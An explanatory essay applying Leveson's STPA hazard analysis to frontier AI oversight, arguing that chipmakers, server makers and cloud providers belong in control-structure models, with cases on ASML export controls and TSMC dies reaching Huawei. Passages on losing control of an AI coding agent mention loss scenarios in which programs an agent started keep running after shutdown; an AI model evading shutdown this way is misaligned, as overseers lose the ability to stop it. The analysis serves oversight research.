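# Chipmakers and cloud providers as controllers in models of frontier AI oversight

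## How a control-structure model works, and who supplies the compute

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Developers train them in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. Other companies usually make the chips, build the servers and run the buildings. A few firms dominate this supply. ASML makes the machines that print chips, Nvidia designs and sells the chips, TSMC manufactures them, and cloud providers rent them out.

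Governments, companies and outside bodies try to keep the development of frontier AI models within safe limits. Safety engineers represent such arrangements with a *control-structure model*, a diagram of who controls what in a system, through which actions and with what feedback. Diagrams of frontier AI usually include the developer but leave out the chipmakers and cloud providers that supply its computing power ("compute"). An analyst who adds these suppliers as controllers may notice hazards missing from the smaller diagram, but may also overestimate the suppliers' power.

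### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The method comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Older techniques explain an accident as a chain of failures and look for a link to strengthen. Leveson objects in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that accidents can happen when no part has failed. In one of her examples, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of water. The software worked as specified and kept the water flow low, so the reactor overheated and its contents escaped through the relief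 valve into the air.

Leveson's theory of such accidents is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she developed at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In STAMP, a system stays safe as long as something enforces the limits on its behaviour that safety requires. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) takes from Leveson's book the view that accidents come from "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints on safety-related behaviour". In the reactor, nothing enforced the constraint that cooling must keep pace with the catalyst.

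A STAMP diagram is built from control loops like that of a thermostat. A *controller* is a person, organisation or program that has a goal and chooses *control actions* to keep a process within safe limits. An *actuator* is the means of carrying out a control action, such as a valve or brake in a machine, or a suspended account or held shipment in a company. *Feedback* is the information the controller receives about the process, including the effects of its actions. The *process model* is what the controller believes about the state of the process, which may be wrong.

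False process models account for many disasters. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded, their sensors produced a burst of noise. The software registered this as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

Managers and ministries can be controllers too. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) models the Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, where a reactor exploded in 2014, with controls at four levels: physical design, operations, management and government. Staff had replaced the catalyst and were warming the reactor with ethylbenzene. The two substances reacted and gave off gas, and a protection system that closed to keep liquid out of the flare also trapped the gas. The operators thought the alarms and swings in pressure were normal,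 and they added heat. Like the plant's designers, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The government's inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper. An investigation limited to the control room would have found little besides operator error and missed these problems at the other levels.

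### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP. Engineers use it to find problems before they cause accidents, and use a related method, CAST, to explain past accidents. Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps, which can be illustrated with the example of a parent running a bath for a small child.

**Losses and hazards.** A *loss* is anything that the people concerned find unacceptable, here a scalded child. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough, here a tub of water hotter than the child's skin can stand. The hazard can exist without the loss, for example while the child is still in the next room. It must also be a state that the system never needs to be in. "There is hot water in the flat" is not a hazard, because nobody could have a warm bath without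 it, and "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard for an airline for the same reason. "The tap sticks" is not a hazard either, because it is one possible cause of the hazard, and an analyst who starts from it will tend to overlook other causes. The analyst can then restate the hazard as a constraint that the water must be below a certain temperature before the child gets in.

In the same step the analyst fixes the *system boundary*, the line between what the model includes and what it treats as surroundings. The handbook advises including the parts that the system's designers have some control over. At a nuclear power station, the release of radioactive material is inside the boundary and the wind is outside it. In the flat, the parent, the taps and the tub are inside. The boiler is harder to place, because the right choice may depend on the model's purpose. If the landlord sets the boiler's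 thermostat, someone writing advice for parents will take the temperature at the hot tap as given, while someone writing building regulations will draw the landlord as a second controller, with the thermostat setting as a control action.

The analyst now draws the control structure as a set of loops. The parent is placed above the water, with arrows pointing down for control actions (opening or closing a tap) and an arrow pointing up for feedback (the feel of the water on a hand). The drawing leaves out the pipes because it shows only decisions and information. Even a rough version can expose a flaw, such as a controller who has to act without feedback, or two controllers who can give contrary orders. The landlord in the wider drawing, for example, can change how hot the water runs but gets no feedback about the bath.

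In a control-structure diagram, the party at the lower end of a downward arrow may not obey the controller above it. Leveson and Thomas stress this point, and also that influence is not control. A child's crying may lead a parent to turn off a tap, but the crying is feedback, because the parent has the goal and the authority and makes the decision. Similarly, pilots who declare an emergency oblige air traffic control to respond but do not control it.

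An *unsafe control action* is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen and claim that the list is provably complete.

| How the control action is unsafe | Example with the bath |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The parent fills the tub from the hot tap and never runs the cold one |
| It is wrong in the circumstances | The parent opens the hot tap fully while the child is sitting in the tub |
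| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The parent runs the cold water only after the child has got in |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The parent closes the cold tap before the water has cooled enough |

An action counts as wrong if it is too much, too little or in the wrong direction. The context in each row matters because opening a hot tap, for example, is usually harmless.

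**Loss scenarios.** In the last step, the analyst asks why a careful parent would do any of these things. Perhaps nobody told the parent to test the water, or a grandparent, acting as a second controller, called out that the bath was too cold. Often the parent's process model is wrong because they tested only the cool end, or relied on last week's experience when the landlord has since turned up the boiler. The analyst also looks for cases where the parent makes the right decision but it has no effect, such as turning on the cold tap when a neighbour's shower has taken all the pressure. To cover deliberate harm, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could forge, block or alter the feedback or the control action. For example, an older brother who wants his turn might lie about having tested the water.

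It is hard to say how much better this works than the older techniques. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that the traditional methods found, and many more, but they developed STPA themselves. Leveson conceded in 2026 that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the technique that the process industry commonly uses, and that the published ones have weaknesses. In the study she rates highest, two expert teams analysed the same fertiliser plant without knowing about an incident that had happened there. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions for the plant to take but missed a requirement for a gas supply valve that contributed to a hydrogen fire. The omission is striking, but the study covered only one plant. Researchers have only recently applied the method to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss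 of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses it to sort the ways people could lose control of an AI system, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) uses it to examine the oversight of a Dutch city's welfare software.

### From the lithography machine to the AI developer

Unlike a control-structure diagram, a supply-chain diagram uses arrows to show the flow of goods, and a sale from one company to another does not show which, if either, controls the other. The useful facts about each supplier for a control-structure model are what it sells, how easily its customers could buy elsewhere, and what it can observe about the next company in the chain. The number of serious competitors is a steadier guide to concentration than market shares, which change from quarter to quarter.

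ASML, a Dutch company, sells lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML is the only company that sells machines that print with it. Nikon and Canon in Japan also sell older generations of machine. ASML's engineers install and service the machines at customers' factories, so the company knows where the machines are and has a fair idea of how they are running. It knows much less about who will buy the chips.

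**TSMC**, in Taiwan, is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips that other companies design. Only Samsung and Intel compete with it in the most advanced processes, and TSMC is by far the largest of the three. It also does much of the packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. A foundry works from the chip's layout, so it can judge roughly what the chip will do. It knows less about the customer. It can identify the company that placed the order, but a different company may use the chip.

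**Nvidia**, a California company, designs AI chips but owns no chip factories, so TSMC makes them. Nvidia sells the chips together with the networking equipment and software that let thousands of them work as one machine. AMD is its main rival on the open market, while Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres. Many of Nvidia's chips go to server makers, distributors and cloud companies, so Nvidia knows who bought them but must often rely on the buyer's word about who uses them. It learns a little more from requests for technical support and repairs.

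Nvidia does know exactly how fast its chips are, and the United States has written its export rules around a measure of speed. *Total processing performance* (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, that is, the number of binary digits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that still serves as a common yardstick, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

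990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

With 8-bit numbers the H100 runs about twice as fast, and since the bit length is half as great, the TPP comes out the same. A seller therefore cannot lower the figure by quoting the speed at another precision. (Nvidia's sales material often gives speeds twice as high, which assume a shortcut that skips zeros; the rules leave it out.)

**Server makers** build the chips into computers, commonly eight H100s to a machine, and add processors, power supplies and cooling. The best-known American makers are Super Micro, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build in very large volumes. This is the least concentrated part of the chain, so a customer turned away by one maker can try several others. A server maker knows the delivery address, the serial numbers and any purpose the buyer has declared for the order. If it also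 installs or repairs the machines, its staff see them in place; otherwise, it tends not to see them after delivery.

**Data centres and clouds** come next. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes their growing concentration to economies of scale, since land, power and cooling cost less per chip in a large facility, and a large training run needs its chips physically close together. The most notable "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest computing operations, are listed there as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Apple, Meta, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Not all of these are open to outside customers; Meta, for instance, computes mainly for itself. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, specialise in renting out AI chips. In some data centres the landlord supplies only space, power and cooling, and sees little of its tenant's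 activity beyond how much electricity it uses.

According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud provider could probably use its billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is running to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one for users, and to work out how much compute each customer has used. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data went into the training, or whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Customers may also disguise their work to mislead a provider that relies on billing and technical data, and Heim and colleagues list preventing this as an unsolved problem.

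The size of a training run is measured in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. American lawmakers have used a figure of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to identify the largest models. If H100s do useful work at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, a run of that size would take one chip about 8,000 years, or 30,000 chips about 97 days. Anyone with a chip's specifications can calculate its TPP before a sale, but the FLOP total depends on what the customer does afterwards. The seller can calculate the most compute an order of chips could ever perform, but only someone who can observe the running machines can tell how much of it went into one model.

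**The AI developer** is at the end of the chain and is normally the only party that sees the code, training data and test results together. It is not always separate from its suppliers, since Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains frontier models. Heim and colleagues note that other developers have close ties to their suppliers, such as OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. They want any duties on compute providers to cover these cases too, so that a company cannot avoid them by classing its compute as internal.

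## A published model that stops at the developer, redrawn with its suppliers

Two recent control-structure models of frontier AI end at the AI developer. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) asks how an AI agent might leak a company's secrets, and defines the system as the company, with the internet outside it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) ask how a company might lose control of an AI agent that writes code for its own engineers. They count control as lost when people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

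Carlucci and colleagues describe a generic company, which they pieced together from the safety policies and risk reports that frontier developers publish, and from laws such as California's SB 53, which requires those developers to publish a safety framework. Their findings therefore concern the public record, and a real company may do better or worse.

### Inside the developer

Carlucci and colleagues draw the system boundary around the developer's organisation because their stakeholders, the people whose losses count, are the developer and its executives. The six losses they list are those of the company's secrets, its ethical and safety standards, its reputation, its revenue, its legal standing, and human control over its code and infrastructure. They acknowledge that society has more at stake. If someone steals an AI model, the company loses its property, but everyone else has to live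 with copies that nobody controls. They leave out society's losses because they think an analysis that mixed them with the company's would be too diffuse to produce usable requirements.

A different stakeholder would need a different boundary, as in the example of the landlord's boiler. A government has some say in how a chip factory chooses its customers, while a developer has none, so a control-structure model for a government can reasonably include the factory.

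The developer's boundary contains three controllers. A safety and security team can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted AI model. A software engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The agent is also a controller, because it writes code and runs commands that alter the company's codebase, the process at the bottom of the diagram. The diagram doesn't include anyone who decides whether the agent has chips to run on.

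Compute does appear in a separate analysis in the same paper, where Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to look for ways that ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. They divided the company's work into six functions and assumed that two of them, the background functions, would stay stable for the length of a coding task. One sets policies and permissions, and the other provides "development infrastructure and compute". The compute function has outputs, such as a compute budget for the agent, but no inputs or controls, so nothing in the analysis can interrupt it.

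That is a fair assumption for a task that lasts a few hours, and it is easy to drop. When Carlucci and colleagues asked how safeguards might weaken over weeks and months, they modeled the setting of policies explicitly and let it vary. They kept compute fixed, but an analyst with a different question could let it vary in the same way.

Their main governance finding comes from a third method, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which examines the plan for a system and looks for control loops with missing parts. Four control actions in the public documents had no named holder:

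- maintaining the policy on what the agent may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of AI
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of an AI model when confidence in it drops

The documents do not specify who has the authority to pause or restrict deployment, or what feedback that person would receive. They do allow a senior safety officer to authorise temporary internal use of an AI model before a full audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the documents name a controller who can expand deployment but none who can contract it. This is slightly too strong, because in their own table the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. However, the documents name nobody who can withdraw an AI model already in use. Carlucci and colleagues point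 out that companies may well have given someone this job without disclosing it. Still, outsiders who cannot tell who inside a company would stop an AI system have good reason to ask who else could.

### The suppliers added

Researchers who apply STPA to AI sometimes mention supply chains. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guideline for using the method on AI, uses "algorithmic supply chain" to mean those who develop, integrate and use an AI system, which leaves out hardware makers.

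At least one STPA model does include chipmakers and cloud providers. *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, an undated, self-published work, covers the whole political economy of AI with fourteen kinds of controller. One kind is compute infrastructure providers, which include chip designers, foundries, large cloud companies and energy companies. The US government appears as six bodies, including the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

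The nine ways that system can fail include job losses, concentrated ownership and a war over chip supply. None involves smuggled chips, a training run hidden from overseers or a failed attempt to cut off compute. The closest is a scenario in which legal thresholds go out of date as better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Putting all suppliers in a single class also makes it impossible to represent a server maker supplying a customer that Nvidia has turned away.

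The table below therefore gives each kind of supplier its own row. It lists what each party could do and learn, which may be more than that party does or learns in practice.

| Party | Control actions | Actuators | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Set export rules; grant or refuse licences; punish violations | Licensing system, customs holds, fines and prosecutions | Licence applications, company reports, inspections, intelligence | Who has controlled chips and what they are doing with them |
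| ASML | Sell or refuse a machine; service it or stop | Shipments, spare parts, engineers' visits | Orders, and what engineers observe at the factory | Which factory has which machine, and what it can print |
| TSMC | Accept or refuse an order; hold finished chips | Production schedule, shipment holds | The chip's layout, the customer's documents | What the chip can do and whom it is for |
| Nvidia | Set a chip's speed; choose buyers; withdraw support | Product design, order system, software and repairs | Orders, buyers' declarations, requests for support | Who will use the chips, and where |
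| Server makers | Accept or refuse an order; withdraw repairs | Shipment holds, service contracts | Delivery addresses, serial numbers, any site visits | Whether the servers are where the buyer says |
| Clouds | Accept or refuse a tenant; limit or withdraw compute | Account system, network access, power to the machines | Identity documents, billing records, technical data | Who the tenant is and what kind of work it is running |

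The government row represents several governments. ASML answers to Dutch authorities and TSMC to Taiwanese authorities, and both may also have to follow American rules. These governments can have different aims, so the diagram may have no single controller at the top. Barrett and colleagues say their work on STPA and loss of control does not yet fully address systems without a single controller.

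The suppliers also differ in when they can act. A server maker can refuse an order, but after delivery it can withhold little except repairs. ASML keeps more leverage after delivery because its machines need regular service. A cloud provider keeps its chips, so it can continue to learn about a tenant and can act at any time. The government relies heavily on these companies for feedback, so if a server maker is wrong about which building its machines are in, the government will probably make the same mistake.

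It is not obvious whether compute providers belong above or below AI companies in a control model. *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* places them below, because the companies pay them. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system can be stopped needs an arrow in the opposite direction, from the cloud provider to its tenant. Both arrows can be right, since a developer that rents most of a provider's chips may be able to dictate terms to the provider, while the provider can still cut off the developer's access.

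### Three hazards

An analyst can use the larger control-structure model to examine three hazards:

- **Diversion.** Controlled chips are in a place, or with a user, that the law does not allow.
- **An unmonitored training run.** A training run large enough to matter for safety is under way, and no body charged with oversight knows about it.
- **Failure to cut off compute.** An AI system that must be stopped still has the chips it runs on.

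Each of these hazards is a state the industry never needs to be in, as STPA requires. "A Chinese company owns American AI chips" would not qualify, because the US government licenses some sales to China. "A developer is training a very large AI model" would not qualify either, because that is a frontier developer's ordinary business. Society would bear most of the losses that could follow from these hazards. For example, a hostile army might gain abilities that the export rules were meant to deny it, or a developer might finish a dangerous AI model that no outsider had a chance to examine.

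The narrower control-structure model cannot represent chip diversion. Suppose a trading company buys servers, declares that it will use them itself, and ships them to a forbidden buyer. No frontier developer has taken part or suffered any of the six losses, and a developer's engineers and safety team could not have prevented the sale. A model that stops at the developer leaves out both the movement of chips from owner to owner and any controller who could act on it.

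The narrower model covers part of the problem of an unmonitored training run. Carlucci and colleagues found no one named as responsible for reporting incidents or for the assessment behind the quarterly risk summaries that California requires. If nobody does this work, regulators may not know what is happening inside a developer. But this does not cover a company the regulators have never heard of, or a known developer that spreads a run over several accounts rented under other names. The larger model adds the cloud provider's billing records as a source of feedback, so the analyst can ask why they did or did not alert anyone.

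The narrower model does best on failure to cut off compute. One of its eight hazards is a deployment with dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown. In one of its loss scenarios, the safety team gives the shutdown order too late because procedures are slow. In another, programs that an agent started keep running after the agent stops. If an ordinary shutdown fails and losses follow, Carlucci and colleagues require other means, such as ending the process at the infrastructure level, isolating the network or revoking the agent's credentials.

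When the developer rents its machines, some of these means belong to the cloud provider, which is not in the diagram. The analyst therefore cannot use the diagram to examine what happens if the provider doubts that the request is genuine, needs a day to find all the machines involved, or receives opposite orders from the developer and a government. If the developer itself does not want to stop, nobody else in the diagram can force it to.

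### Controller, actuator or resource

A row in the table does not make a supplier a controller. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management with nuclear power in mind, argue that successful control has four necessary conditions: a system model, observability, controllability and a preference function. In the terms used here, these correspond roughly to a process model, feedback, the power to act, and a goal. A supplier needs all of them to control a hazard well. To tell whether the control is the supplier's own or somebody else's, it also helps to ask about discretion. The test then has four questions:

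1. Does the supplier have *discretion*, so that it can decide differently depending on what it learns about the process?
2. Does it have a *goal* that includes preventing this hazard, whether by its own choice or because the law requires it?
3. Does it receive *feedback* from which it can form a process model?
4. Does it have the *power to act*, so that its decision changes something?

A supplier that can answer yes to all four is a *controller*. A supplier with limited feedback about its customers is still a controller, though probably a bad one. A supplier that has the power to act but only carries out another party's decision is that party's *actuator*. A supplier is a *resource* if it provides something the process needs but neither makes decisions about the hazard nor carries out anyone else's. The power company that serves a data centre is normally a resource, but if a court orders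 it to disconnect the building, it becomes the court's actuator.

As this example suggests, a company's role depends on the particular action and hazard, so one company can have several roles. A cloud provider may be a controller when it decides whether to accept a suspicious tenant, and the government's actuator when it closes an account under a legal order. If two managers at a developer disagree over whether to pause an AI agent, the provider is only a resource for both.

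A server maker might simply follow a licence list. A clerk compares each buyer's name with a list of companies that may not receive the servers without a licence. The clerk refuses an order only if the name is on the list and there is no licence. The maker has the power to act, since a refusal keeps the servers in the warehouse, but it has no discretion, because the list determines the outcome of every order. Its goal is to obey the list, and it receives no feedback about where the servers end up. It is therefore the government's actuator, and the list is the part of the government's process model that the maker acts on.

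This affects where an analyst looks for the fault. Suppose a company on the government's list sets up a subsidiary under a new name and orders servers through it. The server maker's clerk checks the name, finds no match and ships the order. Every part has worked as specified and the hazard has still occurred, as with the chemical reactor whose software followed its instructions. To prevent this, the government has to keep its list up to date or give the server maker a different task, because a clerk who compared names more carefully would still find no match.

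If the government tells a chipmaker to refuse any buyer it has reason to suspect, someone at the company must decide what counts as suspicious. The chipmaker now has discretion and a legal goal. It also needs feedback, which might mean asking who owns the buyer or visiting the building where the servers are supposed to be. A government that assigns the duty without ensuring the chipmaker can get this feedback has created a controller that is likely to fail.

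### The cost of a larger model

One of Leveson's examples, the crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, shows why it can be worth including suppliers. The pilot wanted to fly to the Rozo radio beacon and typed "R", the identifier on his chart. The flight computer matched this to a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. The same company had supplied the airline's charts and the computer's navigation data without telling airlines that the two differed. An investigator who stopped at the airline could have blamed the pilot's haste or training and never reached the supplier.

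A study of a Dutch city's welfare software also offers a little evidence from AI. De Troya and colleagues brought in ombudsmen and civil society groups alongside city staff, and the participants helped to identify hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, such as citizens being unable to contest a wrong decision. But only eight people took part, and welfare software is very different from the chip trade. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters in other fields, still lists STAMP's usefulness for AI systems as an open question.

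The larger model also takes much more work to analyze. Carlucci and colleagues had only three controllers and seven control actions, but these produced about 250 loss scenarios. They used one instance of a language model to generate the scenarios and another to sort them into about thirty types. The table above has about fourteen control actions, which at the same rate would yield about 500 scenarios, not counting any that arise when two suppliers' actions conflict. An analyst can keep the number down by being less specific, as in the model that puts all compute providers in one class, but may then lose the differences that made the suppliers worth adding.

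The better remedy is to start from one hazard and include only the parties that bear on it. For a failure to cut off compute, those might be the developer, its cloud provider and the government, but not ASML. The concentration of the supply chain also keeps the number of companies manageable for the analyst, except among server makers and small resellers. *Compute governance literature review* notes that this concentration makes regulation simpler too.

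Another objection is that two competent analysts may draw different diagrams. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other people using the same sources would plausibly identify different controllers and hazards. They themselves identified three controllers in their STPA analysis and fifteen in their STECA analysis, which used a different level of detail. Including a dozen companies and several governments leaves more room for disagreement, and the choices can be political. For example, a government that draws itself at the top and a chipmaker below it is taking a position on who is responsible when chips go missing.

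Carlucci and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to make such judgements open to checking, and cannot remove them. This is a reasonable defence if somebody does the checking. A critic can compare an arrow labelled "Nvidia withdraws support" with Nvidia's contracts and past conduct. Leaving the suppliers out is also a choice, and an assumption the analyst never wrote down is harder to check.

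The strongest objection is that the larger model may make commercial decisions look like safety controls. Suppliers' daily decisions about allocating compute strongly affect who can train a frontier AI model, but suppliers usually make them for money. In *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, cloud providers sign exclusive multi-year contracts with leading AI companies, and chip designers promise their best products to their three largest buyers a year ahead. Smaller companies then cannot get enough compute. Someone who saw only this result might think the suppliers were restraining the spread of powerful AI, but they would drop the restraint as soon as a small company offered a better price.

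The analyst asks about goals to avoid this mistake. A supplier that allocates chips purely by price is not a controller for any of the three hazards, however much power it has. If the law gives it a safety duty, it still has its commercial goal, and the two can conflict. Leveson describes how, before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, cost cutting and political pressure led the plant's owners to remove refrigeration, postpone maintenance and reduce the workforce, until almost any slight error could cause a major accident. Carlucci and colleagues include a similar conflict among their types of loss scenario, in which a controller knows the safe action but has something to lose by taking it. The analyst should record a supplier's sales target alongside its legal duty, and ask what its staff will do when a large order looks suspicious near the end of the quarter.

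## ASML and TSMC: controls on who can make AI chips

In 2025 ASML earned more than a quarter of its revenue in China, where the Dutch and American governments limit what it may sell. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese electronics company Huawei in 2020, but by 2024 it had filled another company's orders for millions of parts that apparently went into Huawei's AI processors. Both suppliers influence who has AI chips, but ASML's sales take years to affect which chips data centres have, and TSMC can control who gets a chip only if it knows whom the chip is for.

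### What ASML may sell

ASML's most advanced machines print chips with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked the first sale of one to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which the Dutch had not yet restricted. They bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and IO+ reports that over 300 DUV machines are now running in Chinese factories.

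The better DUV machines are immersion models, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Chinese engineers can print finer circuits by exposing each wafer several times. This costs more and yields fewer working chips, but it lets Huawei produce its Ascend processors, China's main alternative to Nvidia's.

In 2023 the Dutch government began to require export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, and in September 2024 it extended the requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Evertiq's *China 'dissatisfied' with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* describes these two as suited to chips of the 7-nanometre class (smaller numbers mean newer generations). The United States had restricted the same two models in 2023, and claims authority over them because they contain American technology. TrendForce notes that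 it also has stricter rules for particular Chinese companies and factories. Van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, describes the controls on immersion exports as partial because only the more advanced models need a licence.

ASML's role therefore depends on the machine. For EUV, ASML is the Dutch government's actuator, because it has no discretion over sales to China. For the licensed DUV models, ASML finds the customer and applies for a licence, and the government decides whether the machine can be exported. For its other machines, ASML chooses its own buyers, within the American rules on particular companies. It also chooses what to design, so it can build machines that fall outside rules based on specifications. Critics in Congress complained in April 2026 that ASML planned to revive an older immersion model, the NXT:1965i,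 whose specifications would put it outside the Dutch licence requirement.

ASML has discretion and the power to act in the sales it controls, but nothing suggests that it has the goal of limiting China's supply of AI chips. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that it was getting "harder and harder" to argue that the American campaign was about national security. For these sales, ASML is therefore a resource in the control-structure model.

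### Why ASML cannot respond to an event

After delivery, ASML learns about its machines through service visits, but it learns little about the chips they make. A machine prints whatever pattern is on the customer's mask (the stencil for one layer of a circuit), and an engineer can keep the machine in focus without knowing what the circuit is for.

ASML's control actions are also slow to take effect. Suppose a government learned of a dangerous training run in a Chinese data centre and persuaded ASML to stop all business with China that afternoon. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), China's two big memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on sales would hardly affect them at first. A ban on servicing would act sooner, but IO+ estimates, without giving a basis, that yields would still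 take 12 to 18 months to deteriorate. In the first 12 months, a developer with 30,000 H100s could finish three runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, one after another, because chips already in a data centre don't need ASML.

ASML matters for the longer-term question of how many AI chips China will be able to make in several years. That question is only loosely related to the hazard of diversion, since chips that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese customer have not been diverted. It may bear more on unmonitored training runs, because a developer that buys locally made chips has no foreign seller asking how it will use them.

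Slow controls also give buyers time to stockpile, and months of public debate about a ban encourage them to do so. A restriction that takes effect after the machines have been delivered is an unsafe control action of the "too late" kind.

### The MATCH Act and three governments

American lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026 to close the remaining gaps. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *MATCH Act* (2026) would have American agencies immediately begin negotiations with allied countries that supply chipmaking equipment. The agencies would seek countrywide controls on the most important machines and a licence requirement, with a policy of denial, for supplying or servicing equipment at designated factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* regards the servicing clause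 as critical and notes that no president could relax the controls alone once they were in a statute.

The allies would have 150 days to agree. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version allows up to 90 more days under certain conditions. If diplomacy failed and further delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department itself would have to impose controls on the foreign machines.

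The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a narrower version of the MATCH Act on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment removed a type of etching tool from the countrywide ban, leaving only immersion lithography. By late November neither chamber had passed the bill, and its sponsors were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill.

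The Dutch government has formally rejected the bill. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government aimed to stop it from passing. Dutch officials prefer to judge licences case by case and say that export decisions are a national matter. China has adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. If the bill became law, three governments could give ASML conflicting orders. Obeying the United States could break Chinese rules, and the Dutch government could object to the American order.

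A servicing ban would also stop ASML's engineers from visiting the designated factories, so the company would lose most of what it now learns about the machines there. That would make it harder to tell how much the ban had slowed the factories, a side effect that the debate over sales tends to obscure.

### The chips that TSMC made for Sophgo

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019, and in 2020 barred it from getting chips made with American software or technology. Fortune (2024) reports that TSMC, which had made chips for Huawei until then, stopped taking its orders.

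In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart to study them, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. (A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a processor may contain several.) The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

It is not entirely clear whether TechInsights or TSMC noticed the potential violation first. Li, in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, reports that TSMC notified the Commerce Department after the TechInsights discovery. But Li also reports TSMC's statement that it alerted the department promptly after receiving a suspicious order for a chip resembling the Huawei processor. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo at about the same time. In November the Commerce Department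 ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nanometres or better that could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's design. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) dates the deliveries to 2023 and 2024 and puts the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million, which works out to about $170 a die. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two such dies, so three million would be enough for at most 1.5 million processors.

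In STPA terms, TSMC's unsafe control action was accepting Sophgo's orders and shipping dies whose real user was a company forbidden to have them. The same shipments would have done far less harm if Sophgo had wanted the dies for its own servers. The flaw in TSMC's process model was its belief that the customer of record was the user.

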